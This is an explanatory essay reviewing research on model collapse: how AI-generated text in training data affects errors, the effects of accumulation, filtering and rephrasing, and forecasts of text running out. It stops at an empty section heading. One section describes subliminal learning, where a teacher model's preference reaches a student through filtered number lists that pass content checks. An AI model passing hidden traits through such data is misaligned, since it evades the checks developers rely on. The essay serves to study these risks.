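Losing rare text could be a problem for developers long before a model's output becomes obvious nonsense, because they count on errors falling as their training data grow. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) works out how errors change with more data when rare text is missing.

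They start from Zipf's law, under which the item of rank i in order of frequency has a probability proportional to i^(−β), where β is greater than 1. Their simplest learner gives the right answer only for items that appear in its training data. If it trains on T examples from a source that has lost every item rarer than rank k, its error on real data is, leaving out constant factors,

error ≈ T^(−(β−1)/β) + k^(−(β−1))

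The first term falls as the developer adds data, but the second doesn't depend on T. With β = 1.5 and k = 10,000, each term is 0.01 at a million examples. At a billion, the first term is 0.001 and the second is still 0.01, so nearly all of the remaining error comes from the missing tail.

The cutoff depends on how much data the generating model was trained on. In this theory, a model trained on a million examples loses roughly everything beyond rank 10,000, so training on a billion examples of its output works little better than training on the million it learned from. If the cycle repeats with a million examples each time, each further generation adds about 0.01 to the error.

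The settings used to generate text can also remove the tail, as finite sampling does. Many text generators discard the least likely tokens at each step, or use a low "temperature", a setting that shifts probability from rare tokens to common ones. When the tail becomes thinner without disappearing, the theory predicts that errors keep falling as data are added, but more slowly.

Dohmatob and colleagues tested these predictions on Meta's Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on about 2.2 million Wikipedia passages, each 128 tokens long, and had it rewrite the last 32 tokens of each passage from the first 96. Models trained on the rewritten endings improved less with additional data than models trained on the real ones, and output from the second generation was much less useful than output from the first. The team also trained a small model to find the greatest common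 divisor of two numbers. Later models trained only on its answers failed to learn some divisors that a model trained on correct answers learned.

Mixing in 2% of the original text greatly reduced the damage to Llama 2. For the simple learner, the theory predicts that the error levels off for a while, then falls again as if only the human examples counted. In the example above, with a billion examples, the error is about 0.004 if 2% are human, 0.001 if all are, and 0.011 if none are. The recovery is less complete in text than in arithmetic because a passage can continue in many ways, and the model keeps learning the wrong frequencies for those continuations from the generated part.

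The team warns against relying on very obscure material to repair the loss. If a developer adds only items much rarer than the cutoff, the training data still lacks the items between the common ones that the AI text covers and the rare ones just added. The team calls such an addition "worthless". That is true of the rate at which errors fall, but the addition can still make the errors smaller. With the cutoff at rank 10,000, adding everything beyond rank 40,000 would remove about half of the error caused by the missing tail.

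### The assumptions behind the results

The most important assumption is that generated data replace all or most of the earlier data. The general formula in the Nature paper allows each generation to mix the new model's output with the previous generation's data and the original data, but the proofs set the last two shares to zero (the published text had a wrong symbol here, corrected in Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025, *Author Correction*). In the language-model experiment, the original data made up either none or about a tenth of the training set. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* argues that assuming data accumulate is more realistic, and tests what happens when human text stays in the training set.

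In 2026, AI-generated text is still far from replacing human writing on the web. It appears on a fifth to a third of the pages long enough to be worth training on, whereas the experiments that produced severe damage used training sets made up mostly or entirely of generated data.

They also relied on long chains in which each model was trained on its predecessor's output. AI text on the web comes from many different models, and one model may supply rare material that another has lost. But models trained on much the same data may have lost much of the same material. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that researchers had done little work on the long-term effects of models training on one another's output.

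The finding in the Nature paper's summary also applies specifically to "indiscriminate" use of model output. The models trained on whatever their predecessors produced, whereas developers can discard bad text and check some kinds of answer for correctness. Such filtering can remove errors but can't restore a rare fact that no longer appears in the data.

The Nature experiment was also small. Its 125-million-parameter model is tiny by current standards, and fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles involves far less text than pretraining. The results show that models can degrade when they learn mainly from earlier models' output, but not at what rate a new commercial model would degrade. Measuring that would require pretraining models on realistic mixtures of human and AI-generated text.

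## What changes when human-written text stays in the training set

Developers have no reason to discard human-written text, as researchers did in the early collapse experiments, because old web pages still exist when they train a new model and they can keep their own copies. Much of the later research therefore compares two procedures, replacement and accumulation. Under replacement, each generation of models trains only on the previous generation's output. Under accumulation, the original data stay in the training set and each generation adds its output, so the amount of human text stays the same while its share shrinks.

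### Why accumulation limits the error

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared the two procedures in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, using both mathematics and small language models. The mathematics concerns linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs. The first model learns its weights from T real examples with d inputs each, whose answers contain random noise of variance σ². It then answers the same T questions, again with random noise, and the next model learns from those answers. The first model's average squared error on real data, leaving aside the noise in the test answers, is

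E₁ = σ²d / (T − d − 1)

Under replacement, each generation inherits its predecessor's error and adds the same amount again, so the error of generation n is n × E₁. Under accumulation, the batch that arrives in generation i makes up only 1/i of the training set. Its noise moves the weights 1/i as far, and because the error is squared, it adds only 1/i² as much:

Eₙ = E₁ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

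The sum stays below π²/6, or about 1.645, no matter how many terms it has. By generation 10, the error is 10 times E₁ under replacement and about 1.55 times E₁ under accumulation. By generation 100, the multiples are 100 and about 1.63.

Part of the advantage comes from having more data. If the tenth model trains on ten times as many examples, all of them fresh output from the ninth, its error is about 2.9 times E₁, and the error keeps growing slowly in later generations. The rest comes from keeping the older data.

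Accumulation limits the damage, but in this analysis, adding generated data never reduces the error. The tenth model has ten times as much data as the first, yet its error is 55% higher. Ten times as much real data would have cut the error to about a tenth of E₁.

For the language models, the team used TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories. In every generation, they trained a new model from scratch and had it write a collection as large as the original. The smallest model, with 9 million parameters, began with a loss of 1.82 on test stories. By the fourth generation, the loss was 2.39 under replacement and 1.74 under accumulation. By the tenth, it was 2.91 under replacement. Models of up to 126 million parameters followed the same pattern. The slight improvement under accumulation probably reflects longer training, since each model made one pass over a larger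 collection. When the team enlarged the replaced collection to match the accumulated one, the fourth-generation loss was still 2.18, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

Accumulation also kept the loss low when the team generated stories at a low temperature. The loss rose to 9.85 in the tenth generation under replacement, but was 1.75 in the fourth generation under accumulation, almost the same as at the normal temperature.

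These losses are averages, so they can hide the disappearance of rare material. In the team's test with photographs of faces, accumulation preserved the main kinds of variation, but the generated faces seemed to lose details such as glasses. The language experiment shows the benefit of keeping the original data, but it can't show that human writing is special, because OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original data, TinyStories.

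### Training on a fixed budget

When data accumulate, the training set grows with every generation, and so does the computation needed for training. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues therefore tested a compromise in *Collapse or Thrive?* (2024), in which all the data accumulate but each model trains on a random sample of fixed size. They tried it in five settings, from fitting bell curves to pretraining on TinyStories. The loss on real data rose faster than under full accumulation but more slowly than under replacement, and it usually levelled off.

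Random sampling weakens the protection because it reduces the amount of original text as well as its share. If every generation adds a batch of equal size, the tenth model's sample contains about a tenth as much original text as the first model's. A developer who knows which text is original can avoid this by including all of it in every training set and sampling only from the rest.

The same team worked out what full accumulation does to the bell curves of the previous section. With n numbers per generation, the average variance levels off at

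sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

of its original value. For n = 100 that is 98.4%, whereas under replacement the variance eventually vanishes.

They also tested whether the amount of real data matters more than its share. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters on mixtures of real and generated answers to instructions, and found that both matter. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding about 1,000 generated ones lowered the loss. With more real examples, adding generated ones almost always raised the loss, and removing all the generated ones sometimes helped more than doubling the real data. Fine-tuning sets are tiny compared with pretraining sets, so the threshold doesn't carry over to pretraining. But developers with plenty of human text have more reason to worry about generated text in the mixture than developers with little.

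### A floor under the error

Even if the error stays bounded, contamination could still waste the money that a developer spends on more data. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) examined this possibility in *Strong Model Collapse*, again with linear regression. In their main result, a developer trains once on n examples, with no chain of generations. A share p of the examples comes from a generator whose weights are slightly wrong. The generator's own error, c², is the average squared difference between its answers and the right ones, before noise.

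The new model treats all the examples alike, so with enough data it settles on a compromise. Its weights end up a fraction p of the way from the right weights to the generator's. Squaring that gap gives the second term of the result, which for large n is roughly

error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

The first term shrinks as the developer adds data, and the second doesn't. With 100 inputs, σ² = 1 and c² = 1, a value that the team classes as very low quality, the errors are approximately:

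| Training examples | No generated examples | 1% generated | 10% generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1 million | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |
| 100 million | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

According to the paper's summary, even 1% of generated data can cause collapse. Collapse here means that the model stops improving as the developer adds data at the same mixture, not that it gets worse. When p is small, the error floor is far below the generator's error. If a fifth to a third of a training set were AI-generated, as on the longer web pages of mid-2026, the formula would put the floor at 4% to 11% of the generator's error, so a new model could still become about 9 to 25 times as accurate as the models that wrote the contaminating text. The formula is too simple to forecast how language models will perform, but it suggests that slight contamination of the web is a distant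 limit rather than an immediate danger.

The floor depends on the assumption that c² stays the same as the data grow. If later AI-generated text comes from better models, c² and the floor both fall. The gap also depends on the kind of text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports no degradation from a single round of training on rephrased web text, but higher losses from textbook-style text that a model wrote from scratch.

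The formula applies to wrong examples whether or not a machine produced them, because the team counts any data as synthetic if its distribution differs from that of the test data. A batch of badly scanned books, or of books in a style that users no longer want, could therefore create its own floor.

The team's experiments give stronger evidence that generated data slows improvement than that it limits how far the error can fall. When they trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, the error levelled off unless the generated share was close to zero. When they trained a 124-million-parameter language model on mixtures of original and generated children's stories, generated text slowed the improvement; they expected a plateau to follow but did not observe one. As with TinyStories, a language model had written the "original" stories.

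Dohmatob and colleagues also tested whether giving generated examples less weight would solve the problem. In their model, the best weight for these examples approaches zero as the amount of data grows, which amounts to discarding them. A developer also has to know which examples are generated. The team therefore recommends preserving and labelling real data.

### Different meanings of collapse

The two regression results are compatible. In the accumulation example, the tenth model's error is bounded, but ten times as much data has brought no improvement. One side calls this avoiding collapse, though the other could count the lack of improvement as collapse.

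Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, read 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. Under some, a model collapses if its error on real data rises at all, rises catastrophically or grows without limit. Under others, it collapses if its output loses variety, merges or loses whole groups of data, loses rare items, or includes things that the real data never contained. One definition concerns a change in how much a model gains from additional data, which is the kind *Strong Model Collapse* describes.

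In image experiments by Alemohammad and colleagues, when generated faces accumulated alongside the original photographs, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues saw collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw evidence against collapse in the same chart because the error had stopped rising. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) points out that many of the theorems concern an average over many chains of models, while a developer can afford to run only one.

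Schaeffer and colleagues don't expect error to rise catastrophically or without limit, because real data remain available and developers keep improving their filters. They do expect models to lose some rare material, though they can't say how much or how fast, and they think the benefit of additional data may change. Schaeffer and his colleague Sanmi Koyejo also worked on both accumulation papers, so their assessment isn't neutral. Still, they concede the loss of rare material, which is the point most relevant to old books. A dealer's unsold regional history, for example, could disappear from a model while the model's average error hardly changes.

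### Checking generated text before training

A developer who can't identify AI-generated text might still be able to remove the bad examples, whoever wrote them. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how good such a check has to be. In their simplest case, a generator sorts examples into two classes and gets a share e of them wrong. A checker then keeps a fraction φ of the correct examples and a fraction ψ of the wrong ones. With unlimited data, the next model learns whatever most of the remaining examples say, so it succeeds if

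(1 − e)φ > eψ, or equivalently e < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

Without any checking, φ and ψ are equal and the limit is 50% wrong answers. A checker that keeps 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones raises the limit to 75%, so even an imperfect checker can be very useful. Above the limit, the model learns the opposite of the truth.

The team then trained a model to calculate eigenvalues, numbers that describe a matrix, from 200,000 solved examples. A second model trained on 10 million of the first one's unchecked answers did worse than the first, despite having 50 times as many examples. A perfect check of those answers nearly doubled the accuracy. The first model's confidence was a poor guide to quality. For 60% of problems, at least one of its 50 most probable answers was correct to within 1%, but the most probable one was correct for only 19%.

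Prose is harder to check. Feng and colleagues tested ways of selecting AI-written news summaries for training, and the only reliable one was to compare them with human-written summaries. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on an eighth of a collection of human summaries, used it to summarise all the articles, and kept the eighth of its output that most resembled the human versions. A model trained on this selection beat one trained on the entire human collection. But when they used Llama 3 to make the selection, the result was about as good as choosing at random, even though Llama 3 writes better summaries.

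*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses biased checkers and finds that their short-term benefit depends on their bias, their strictness and the amount of generated data. This limits what a web filter can do, because most prose has no correct answer to check it against.

### When people keep writing

Most of these studies start with one set of real data and then add only generated data. On the web, new human writing keeps arriving, mixed with unlabelled AI-generated text. Two theoretical papers from 2026 deal with this case.

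Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, fit a bell curve in several dimensions to a growing collection of data. For each new batch, they calculate what fraction of the whole collection is real data from that batch. The fitted curve converges on the true one if and only if the sum of these fractions over all rounds grows without limit. With batches of equal size, the batch added in round t makes up about 1/t of the collection, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit. Any constant share of real data in each batch, even 1%, is therefore enough in the long run.

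The estimate of the mean improves at the best possible rate as long as less than half of each batch is AI-generated. Above half, it improves more slowly as that share rises. In most counts of new web pages, between a third and a half are AI-generated, so new text may be close to the threshold while the web as a whole is still well below it.

Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, reach a similar result without assuming a bell curve. Suppose that a model's error on clean data falls as n^(−s), and that a share r of every new batch is human. After t rounds the error falls at least as fast as

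t^(−min(s, r))

apart from a logarithmic factor when s and r are equal. If s is 0.5 and three quarters of each batch is human, contamination doesn't slow learning. If only a quarter is human, halving the guaranteed error takes 16 times as many rounds, compared with 4 times on clean data. A slow learner has less to lose. With s = 0.1, contamination makes no difference to the rate until the human share falls below 10%. The theorem also has an awkward corollary for anyone collecting old books, which is that if the human data are themselves unrepresentative, the models converge on the unrepresentative version.

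Both papers assume that the learning method would reach the truth if it had enough real data. But actual models also make systematic errors that more data don't remove. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) studies a type of model widely used for images. Each round of training combined fresh real data with generated data from the latest model only. One source of error, truncation, was enough to make the models drift progressively further from the real data. The optimistic theorems may therefore apply less well to language models than to bell curves.

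According to *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), when many models learn from one another, a model can learn entirely from another model's output without collapsing, provided that the other model draws only on stable sources, such as a fixed stock of human text. Collapse spreads from models with no stable source to all the models that learn from them.

### What a fixed stock of human text is worth

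The real web most resembles the setting studied by Turgeman and Tirer and by Wang and colleagues, in which old text remains, people keep writing and nobody labels the AI-generated part. Turgeman and Tirer proved that keeping a fixed stock of human text in this setting holds the expected squared error of the estimated mean to at most twice its first-generation value, whatever share of the later data is AI-generated. That first value is inversely proportional to the size of the original stock, so doubling the stock halves the limit. But if no new human text arrives, the error never converges to zero. Continued improvement therefore requires new human writing, which books printed before 2022 can't replace.

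In *Strong Model Collapse*, clean text has a more modest role, because adding it to a contaminated training set only dilutes the contamination. If a quarter of a training set is AI-generated, adding human-written books equal to a tenth of the set lowers that share to 22.7% and the error floor by about 17%. A filter that removed half of the AI-generated text, and no human text, would lower the share to 14.3% and the error floor by about 67%. By this measure, a good detector is a better first purchase than books for a developer worried about contamination.

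Knowing that text is human-written is still useful. A developer can include all of it in every training run instead of leaving its inclusion to chance, and can use it as a source of trustworthy examples for testing detectors and checking generated text. Neither use requires the text to come from printed books. Schaeffer and colleagues consider the idea of setting aside human-written data while it is still abundant, and reply that the leading AI companies have already collected it.

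## Effects measured in real training runs

Some researchers have pretrained models on web text containing a realistic amount of AI-generated writing and compared the results. These experiments are closer to commercial practice than those in which each model is trained only on the output of the one before it, although the models are small by 2026 standards.

### Hugging Face's check of 2024

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, made an early check while building FineWeb, after noticing that some Common Crawl snapshots produced much better models than others. According to *FineWeb*, the team trained two models of 1.8 billion parameters on each of 96 crawls, dating from 2013 to April 2024. Each model was trained on 27 billion tokens drawn at random from its crawl, after basic filtering and removing duplicates.

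Models trained on the last few crawls did well on the benchmarks, and the team wondered whether AI-generated text partly explained this. The team knew of no foolproof detector, so it counted seven expressions that ChatGPT uses often, including "delve", "rich tapestry" and "as a large language model". Their frequency stayed roughly constant until a crawl from spring 2023 and then rose steeply.

The team concluded only that AI-generated text did not seem to do drastic harm. It added that such text might even help in small training runs, and that results might differ in much larger ones. On a later page about synthetic data, Hugging Face summarised the result of the same check as "no degradation", a stronger claim than the original evidence supports.

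The crawls differed in many ways besides their AI-generated text. The team looked for other causes of the uneven scores, such as changes in the most common web addresses or leaked test questions, and found no conclusive explanation. If AI-generated text had lowered a recent crawl's score by one point and some unknown improvement had raised it by two, the crawl would still have scored higher than earlier ones. To isolate the effect of AI-generated text, the team would have had to train models on the same crawl with and without its AI-generated pages.

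There was also less AI-generated text to measure in April 2024. Projecting backwards, the growth rates estimated by Visokay and colleagues suggest that it appeared on roughly 7% of the longer pages that month, less than a third of the share in August 2026.

### Training on a known share of generated text

For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), most of them at Meta, trained more than 1,000 models from scratch and set the share of AI-generated text in the training data themselves. The models had 100 million to 3 billion parameters and were trained on up to 200 billion tokens. The natural text came from unfiltered English Common Crawl pages, and a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters generated the rest.

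The Mistral model produced three kinds of text. It rewrote web pages in clear, encyclopedia-like English, rewrote others as questions and answers, and wrote textbook chapters from scratch, with only keywords or outlines taken from the web. Kang and colleagues then trained models on each kind alone and on mixtures in which it made up one third or two thirds of the tokens. They measured the loss on human-written test collections covering 14 subject areas and on Wikipedia articles. For models with 1 billion parameters, the results compared with ordinary web text were as follows:

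| Generated text | Alone | Two thirds of the mixture | One third of the mixture | Best share in a finer search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia-style rewriting | About the same | Better | Better | About 30% |
| Questions and answers | About the same | Better | Better | About 50% for small runs, about 30% for larger ones |
| Textbook chapters | Notably worse | Worse | Better after about 20 billion tokens | Often below 5% for small runs, higher for larger ones |

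At larger data budgets, a mixture with one third rephrased text needed a tenth to a fifth as many tokens as web text to reach the same loss.

To estimate where further training would lead, the team fitted the formula

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted separately for each mixture. The first two terms shrink as the model and its training set grow, so E is the loss that would remain with both unlimited. The estimated E was lower for every mixture containing generated text than for web text alone. By contrast, the theory in *Strong Model Collapse* predicts that mixing in generated data raises the floor.

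The two results differ partly because the theory treats natural data as a perfect sample of the test data. Unfiltered web pages are not, so training on them alone leaves an error that rephrasing can reduce. However, the generated text's word frequencies were further from those of the test collections than Common Crawl's were, and Kang and colleagues don't fully explain why the generated text helped.

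The best share is also known less precisely than "about 30%" suggests. The finer search, which used roughly 400 additional models, tested shares of 20% and 50% but none in between. Larger models tolerated generated text less well, and the advantage of a mix with one-third textbook chapters seemed to shrink as models grew. Each experiment covered a single round of training, so the results can't rule out slow damage over many generations.

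The comparison with unfiltered pages is another weakness, because no leading developer would use pages without filtering them. Rewriting a messy page removes menus and broken sentences, but a good filter would have removed many such pages.

### Synthetic data in developers' own training sets

Developers already add generated text to their training sets on purpose. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA built a large pretraining set from Common Crawl. Heavy filtering had improved earlier sets such as FineWeb-Edu, but it removed about 90% of the data, leaving too little for a training run of 15 trillion tokens like that of Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA therefore combined several quality classifiers, relied less on simple filtering rules and used language models to rephrase web text.

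Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) report in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* that NVIDIA rephrased two trillion tokens and that several other recent models used hundreds of billions of generated tokens in pretraining. They call synthetic data a standard component of training. Their team, mostly at Hugging Face, released FinePhrase, a public set of 486 billion tokens of rephrased web text.

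The FinePhrase experiments used a stronger comparison than Kang and colleagues did. Niklaus and colleagues trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, half of them rephrased and half from the FineWeb pages that a classifier had rated most educational. They compared these models' average scores on 12 benchmarks with those of models trained only on human web text. Training on the most educational FineWeb pages alone gave a score of 11.82, and training on DCLM, another carefully filtered web collection, gave 13.77.

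Most of the rewriting methods that other developers had published scored below DCLM. Rewriting in the style of Wikipedia, which closely resembles one of the methods in Kang and colleagues' mixtures, scored 13.14. That was better than the pages the team started with, but not better than the best human text available. Turning pages into maths problems with worked solutions scored 15.31, and turning them into tables with a question attached scored 14.83. In *BeyondWeb* (2025), the data company DatologyAI promotes its own framework for generating synthetic data. Niklaus and colleagues tested two of the framework's rewriting strategies separately, and neither beat DCLM.

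A larger model did not necessarily write better training text. In the maths test, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model produced text that scored 14.76, slightly less than text from the 1-billion-parameter version. Kang and colleagues also found no gain from replacing an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a 70-billion-parameter one. So better models will not automatically make AI-generated text more useful for training. However, the facts in both experiments came from existing pages, and a stronger model might have a larger advantage when it has to supply the facts itself.

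Niklaus and colleagues also found that varied output mattered more than consistent formatting. So a developer can benefit from synthetic data and still have good reason to worry that it is too uniform.

### AI-generated text that no developer selected

The one-third share of rephrased text that worked well for Kang and colleagues is close to the share of AI-generated text on longer web pages in mid-2026, but this doesn't show that web contamination also speeds up training. A developer who rephrases web pages chooses the pages, the instructions and the model, tests the result by training small models on it, and drops whatever doesn't help. Most of the information in the rephrased text still comes from the original page.

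An AI-generated web page may not be based on any source, and its publisher probably wanted to attract visitors rather than teach a model. A developer also can't keep the share of such text at the most useful level because, as *Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026) points out, nobody can be certain where any individual example in a contaminated collection came from.

The textbook chapters are therefore better evidence of the effects of contamination than the rephrased pages, because the Mistral model wrote them without a source document. Training on the chapters alone or in large amounts gave poor results, but a mix containing one third chapters still did better than unfiltered web text once the training run was long enough. Even this comparison probably understates the harm from AI-generated text on the web, since Kang and colleagues instructed the model to write clear, accurate teaching material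 and varied the intended audience.

Direct tests of contamination are rare. Barbaro, Dyka and Palumbo ran one using FineWeb and a detector from UncovAI, which supplies such tools. They trained models on data that included AI-generated text, on a version without the text the detector had flagged, and on a version with some of the human text removed instead. The last version is a useful control because removing any text shrinks the training set. They report that AI-generated text seemed to reduce the model's abilities, and that the model trained on a smaller, human-written set did better.

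This is the most relevant kind of experiment for the booksellers' argument, and its result supports them. But if page templates trigger UncovAI's detector, as they seemed to trigger Open Pangram, the improvement could come partly from removing repetitive pages written by humans. The original FineWeb also consists mainly of crawls from before ChatGPT, so a random sample would contain very little AI-generated text, and a clear effect from removing so little would be surprising.

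A more convincing test would repeat the comparison with larger models and a crawl from 2026, and its control version would remove human-written pages of the same length and quality as the AI-generated ones. The evidence so far is consistent with modest harm from contamination at present levels, but shows little sign of the severe deterioration seen in the early collapse experiments.

### Losses that an average hides

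The rarer a kind of text is, the less the average loss rises when a model gets worse at predicting it. Suppose regional history makes up 0.1% of the tokens in a test, and the loss on those tokens rises by 0.5, meaning the model gives the correct next token about 40% less probability. The average loss over the whole test rises by only 0.0005. Kang and colleagues' formula predicted the results of their longest runs with an average error of 0.41%, or about 0.01 if the loss is around 3, so an experiment of that kind could not have detected the damage.

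Measurements of the text give some reason to expect a loss of variety. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-generated web texts were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than human-written ones, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*. The team tested six common beliefs about AI's effect on the web and found support for only two, this greater similarity and an increasingly upbeat tone. Some of the similarity may reflect what people ask AI to write, since sales pages tend to resemble one another whoever writes them.

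*Voice Under Revision* (2026) avoids that difficulty by comparing personal stories with AI rewrites of the same stories. It used an older model, GPT-2, to measure how predictable each version was. Rewriting with a general instruction made the stories more predictable, lowering their average perplexity from 22.8 to 17.7 for GPT-5.4, 20.7 for Claude Sonnet and 21.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The drop was about five times as large for GPT-5.4 as for Gemini.

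Rewriting doesn't have to make text this uniform. *RePro* (2025) trained a model to rephrase web pages while preserving their style, structure and genre, and reports that manual inspection of many examples showed no reduction in diversity. This is weak evidence, because someone reading one page at a time can easily miss a pattern that recurs across a million pages.

Visokay and colleagues expect earlier language models to increasingly shape the conventions and style of newer ones. They estimate that nearly four fifths of the growth in AI-generated text since late 2021 came from less-linked parts of the web, where their sample included the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder and an Elks Lodge in Florida. Such sites probably also contain local details published nowhere else. However, training on narrower text does not necessarily make a model equally narrow, particularly while most of the training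 text is human-written.

### Traits passed on through unrelated data

AI-generated text can also pass on a model's preferences without mentioning them. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment and repeat it with several models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*.

The researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats and then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They keep only the answers that consist entirely of correctly formatted numbers and fine-tune a second model, the student, on about 10,000 of them, without the instruction about cats. When asked for its favorite animal, the student sometimes names cats far more often than it did before fine-tuning, although no animal appeared in its training data.

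In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, teacher and student had to share a base model, meaning that both started from the same pretrained parameters. The explanation is easiest to see in a simplified case. Suppose that the teacher's parameters differ from the shared starting point by a small set of changes, d. These changes give the teacher its love of cats, but they also slightly alter the numbers it produces, by about Jd, where J is the table of how much each output changes when each parameter does. If the student learns to match the teacher's outputs by reducing the squared difference, its first training step is proportional to JᵀJd. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own changes is

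d · (JᵀJd) = |Jd|²

which can never be negative. Copying the numbers therefore tends to move the student's parameters in the teacher's direction, and the love of cats can come with them. A student with different starting parameters has a different J, so nothing guarantees that copying the same numbers will have this effect.

A student model can sometimes pick up a teacher's preference even when the two don't share a base model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested Pythia, a family of small research models, and compared the students with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased model. When teacher and student had the same base model, 97% of students gave the target animal a higher probability than any control did, and the median increase among those students was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting parameters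 and had read their pretraining data in different orders, 19% of students exceeded every control, and the median increase among them was 0.8 points. A few of these unrelated pairs showed much larger effects, up to 61 points.

Some of the signal was in how often the teacher began an answer with each number. When Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the answers with a random draw that matched only those frequencies, 40% to 92% of the effect remained in the Pythia models and 5% to 36% in the OLMo models.

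Researchers disagree about how fragile the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to a model instead of all its parameters, and it disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the opening instructions. In one test, 50% of a student model's answers named wolves with the instructions used in training, but only 13% did without them, compared with 9% before training. Tang and colleagues did get the effect by training a whole Pythia model, so it can't be purely a product of LoRA.

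All of these experiments fine-tuned an existing model on data from one teacher. A new model trained from random parameters on the open web does not share a starting point with any of the models that wrote the AI-generated pages. Those pages also come from many models with different traits, and are mixed with human writing. Subliminal learning is therefore unlikely to occur through ordinary contamination. However, Tang and colleagues cite other work in which preferences passed between unrelated model families through filtered prose, which can carry more hints than numbers.

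The risk is greater for a developer who fine-tunes one version of a model on synthetic data generated by another version. Checking the text for unwanted content might not help, since the researchers had already removed everything except numbers.

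## Whether usable text is running out

The best-known forecast was that AI developers would exhaust the internet's text between 2026 and 2032. The training sets that developers have described since that forecast are still much smaller than the supply of text on the web, although GeekWeek wrote that they have already exhausted the internet's resources. Good text is scarcer, and there is already too little of it in some languages and subjects.

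### How Epoch AI estimated the stock

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, made the forecast and revised it heavily in 2024. Most of the team worked at Epoch AI. They began with the indexed web, meaning the pages a search engine can find. They estimated that Google's index holds about 250 billion pages, that an average page contains about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and that a token takes up about 4 bytes:

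250 billion × 7,000 / 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

All three numbers are uncertain. The team ran a simulation to account for this and got a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Most of that spread comes from uncertainty about the number of pages. Using the same method, the team estimated that Common Crawl holds about 130 trillion tokens. It also estimated that the whole web, including social media and other pages that search engines can't reach, holds 3,100 trillion, based on the number of internet users and how much they write.

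Two adjustments turn the raw stock into a usable one. Judging by experiments with filters, the team believed that developers could use between 10% and 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without making their models much worse. Developers can also train on the same text for several epochs, which the team treated as multiplying the stock by up to five. With round values from within these ranges, a fifth of the text used to three times its value, the result is

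510 trillion × 0.2 × 3 ≈ 300 trillion tokens

Epoch AI's summary, also called *Will we run out of data?*, gives the same central estimate of 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. That estimate already includes repeated use of only about 100 trillion different tokens, so multiplying it by four because models can train for four epochs would count repetition twice.

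The 2022 version of the forecast put the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and predicted that developers would use it up by 2024. It assumed that roughly half of such text came from curated collections such as books and scientific papers. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web text could work better than those collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. Allowing for repetition raised it by another factor of two to five. The forecast date moved by four years between versions and could change again.

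### When training sets would catch up

To project demand, Villalobos and colleagues combined two methods. One extended the past growth of training sets, about 2.4-fold a year. The other started from computing power. By a common rule of thumb, a developer gets the best model for a given amount of computation by using about 20 tokens per parameter, and training takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter per token. If C is the total number of operations, the best number of tokens is

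D = √(20C/6)

In the combined projection, a single training run uses the entire stock in 2028, with an 80% range of 2026 to 2032. Such a run would take about 5 × 10²⁸ operations and, according to the formula, about 400 trillion tokens, which is close to the usable stock the team projected for that year.

The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations according to Epoch AI, a hundredth of that level. The formula gives about 40 trillion tokens for a run of this size. If a 40-trillion-token training set grows 2.5-fold a year, the time it takes to reach a stock of S trillion tokens is

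years = log(S/40) / log(2.5)

It would reach 100 trillion, roughly the amount of distinct usable text, in one year, and 300 trillion in about 2.2 years. A stock of 1,200 trillion, slightly above the top of Epoch's range, would last about 3.7 years, so even a fourfold error in the stock changes the date it runs out by only a year and a half. New supplies wouldn't delay that date much either. If someone found another 10 trillion tokens of good text and repetition tripled their value, the 300 trillion would last about five weeks longer.

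Developers often use far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run. Epoch calls this overtraining. It calculated that overtraining by a factor of 5 would use up the stock by 2027, and by a factor of 100 by 2025. The year 2025 has passed, and no published training set has come close to 300 trillion tokens.

### Training sets since the forecast

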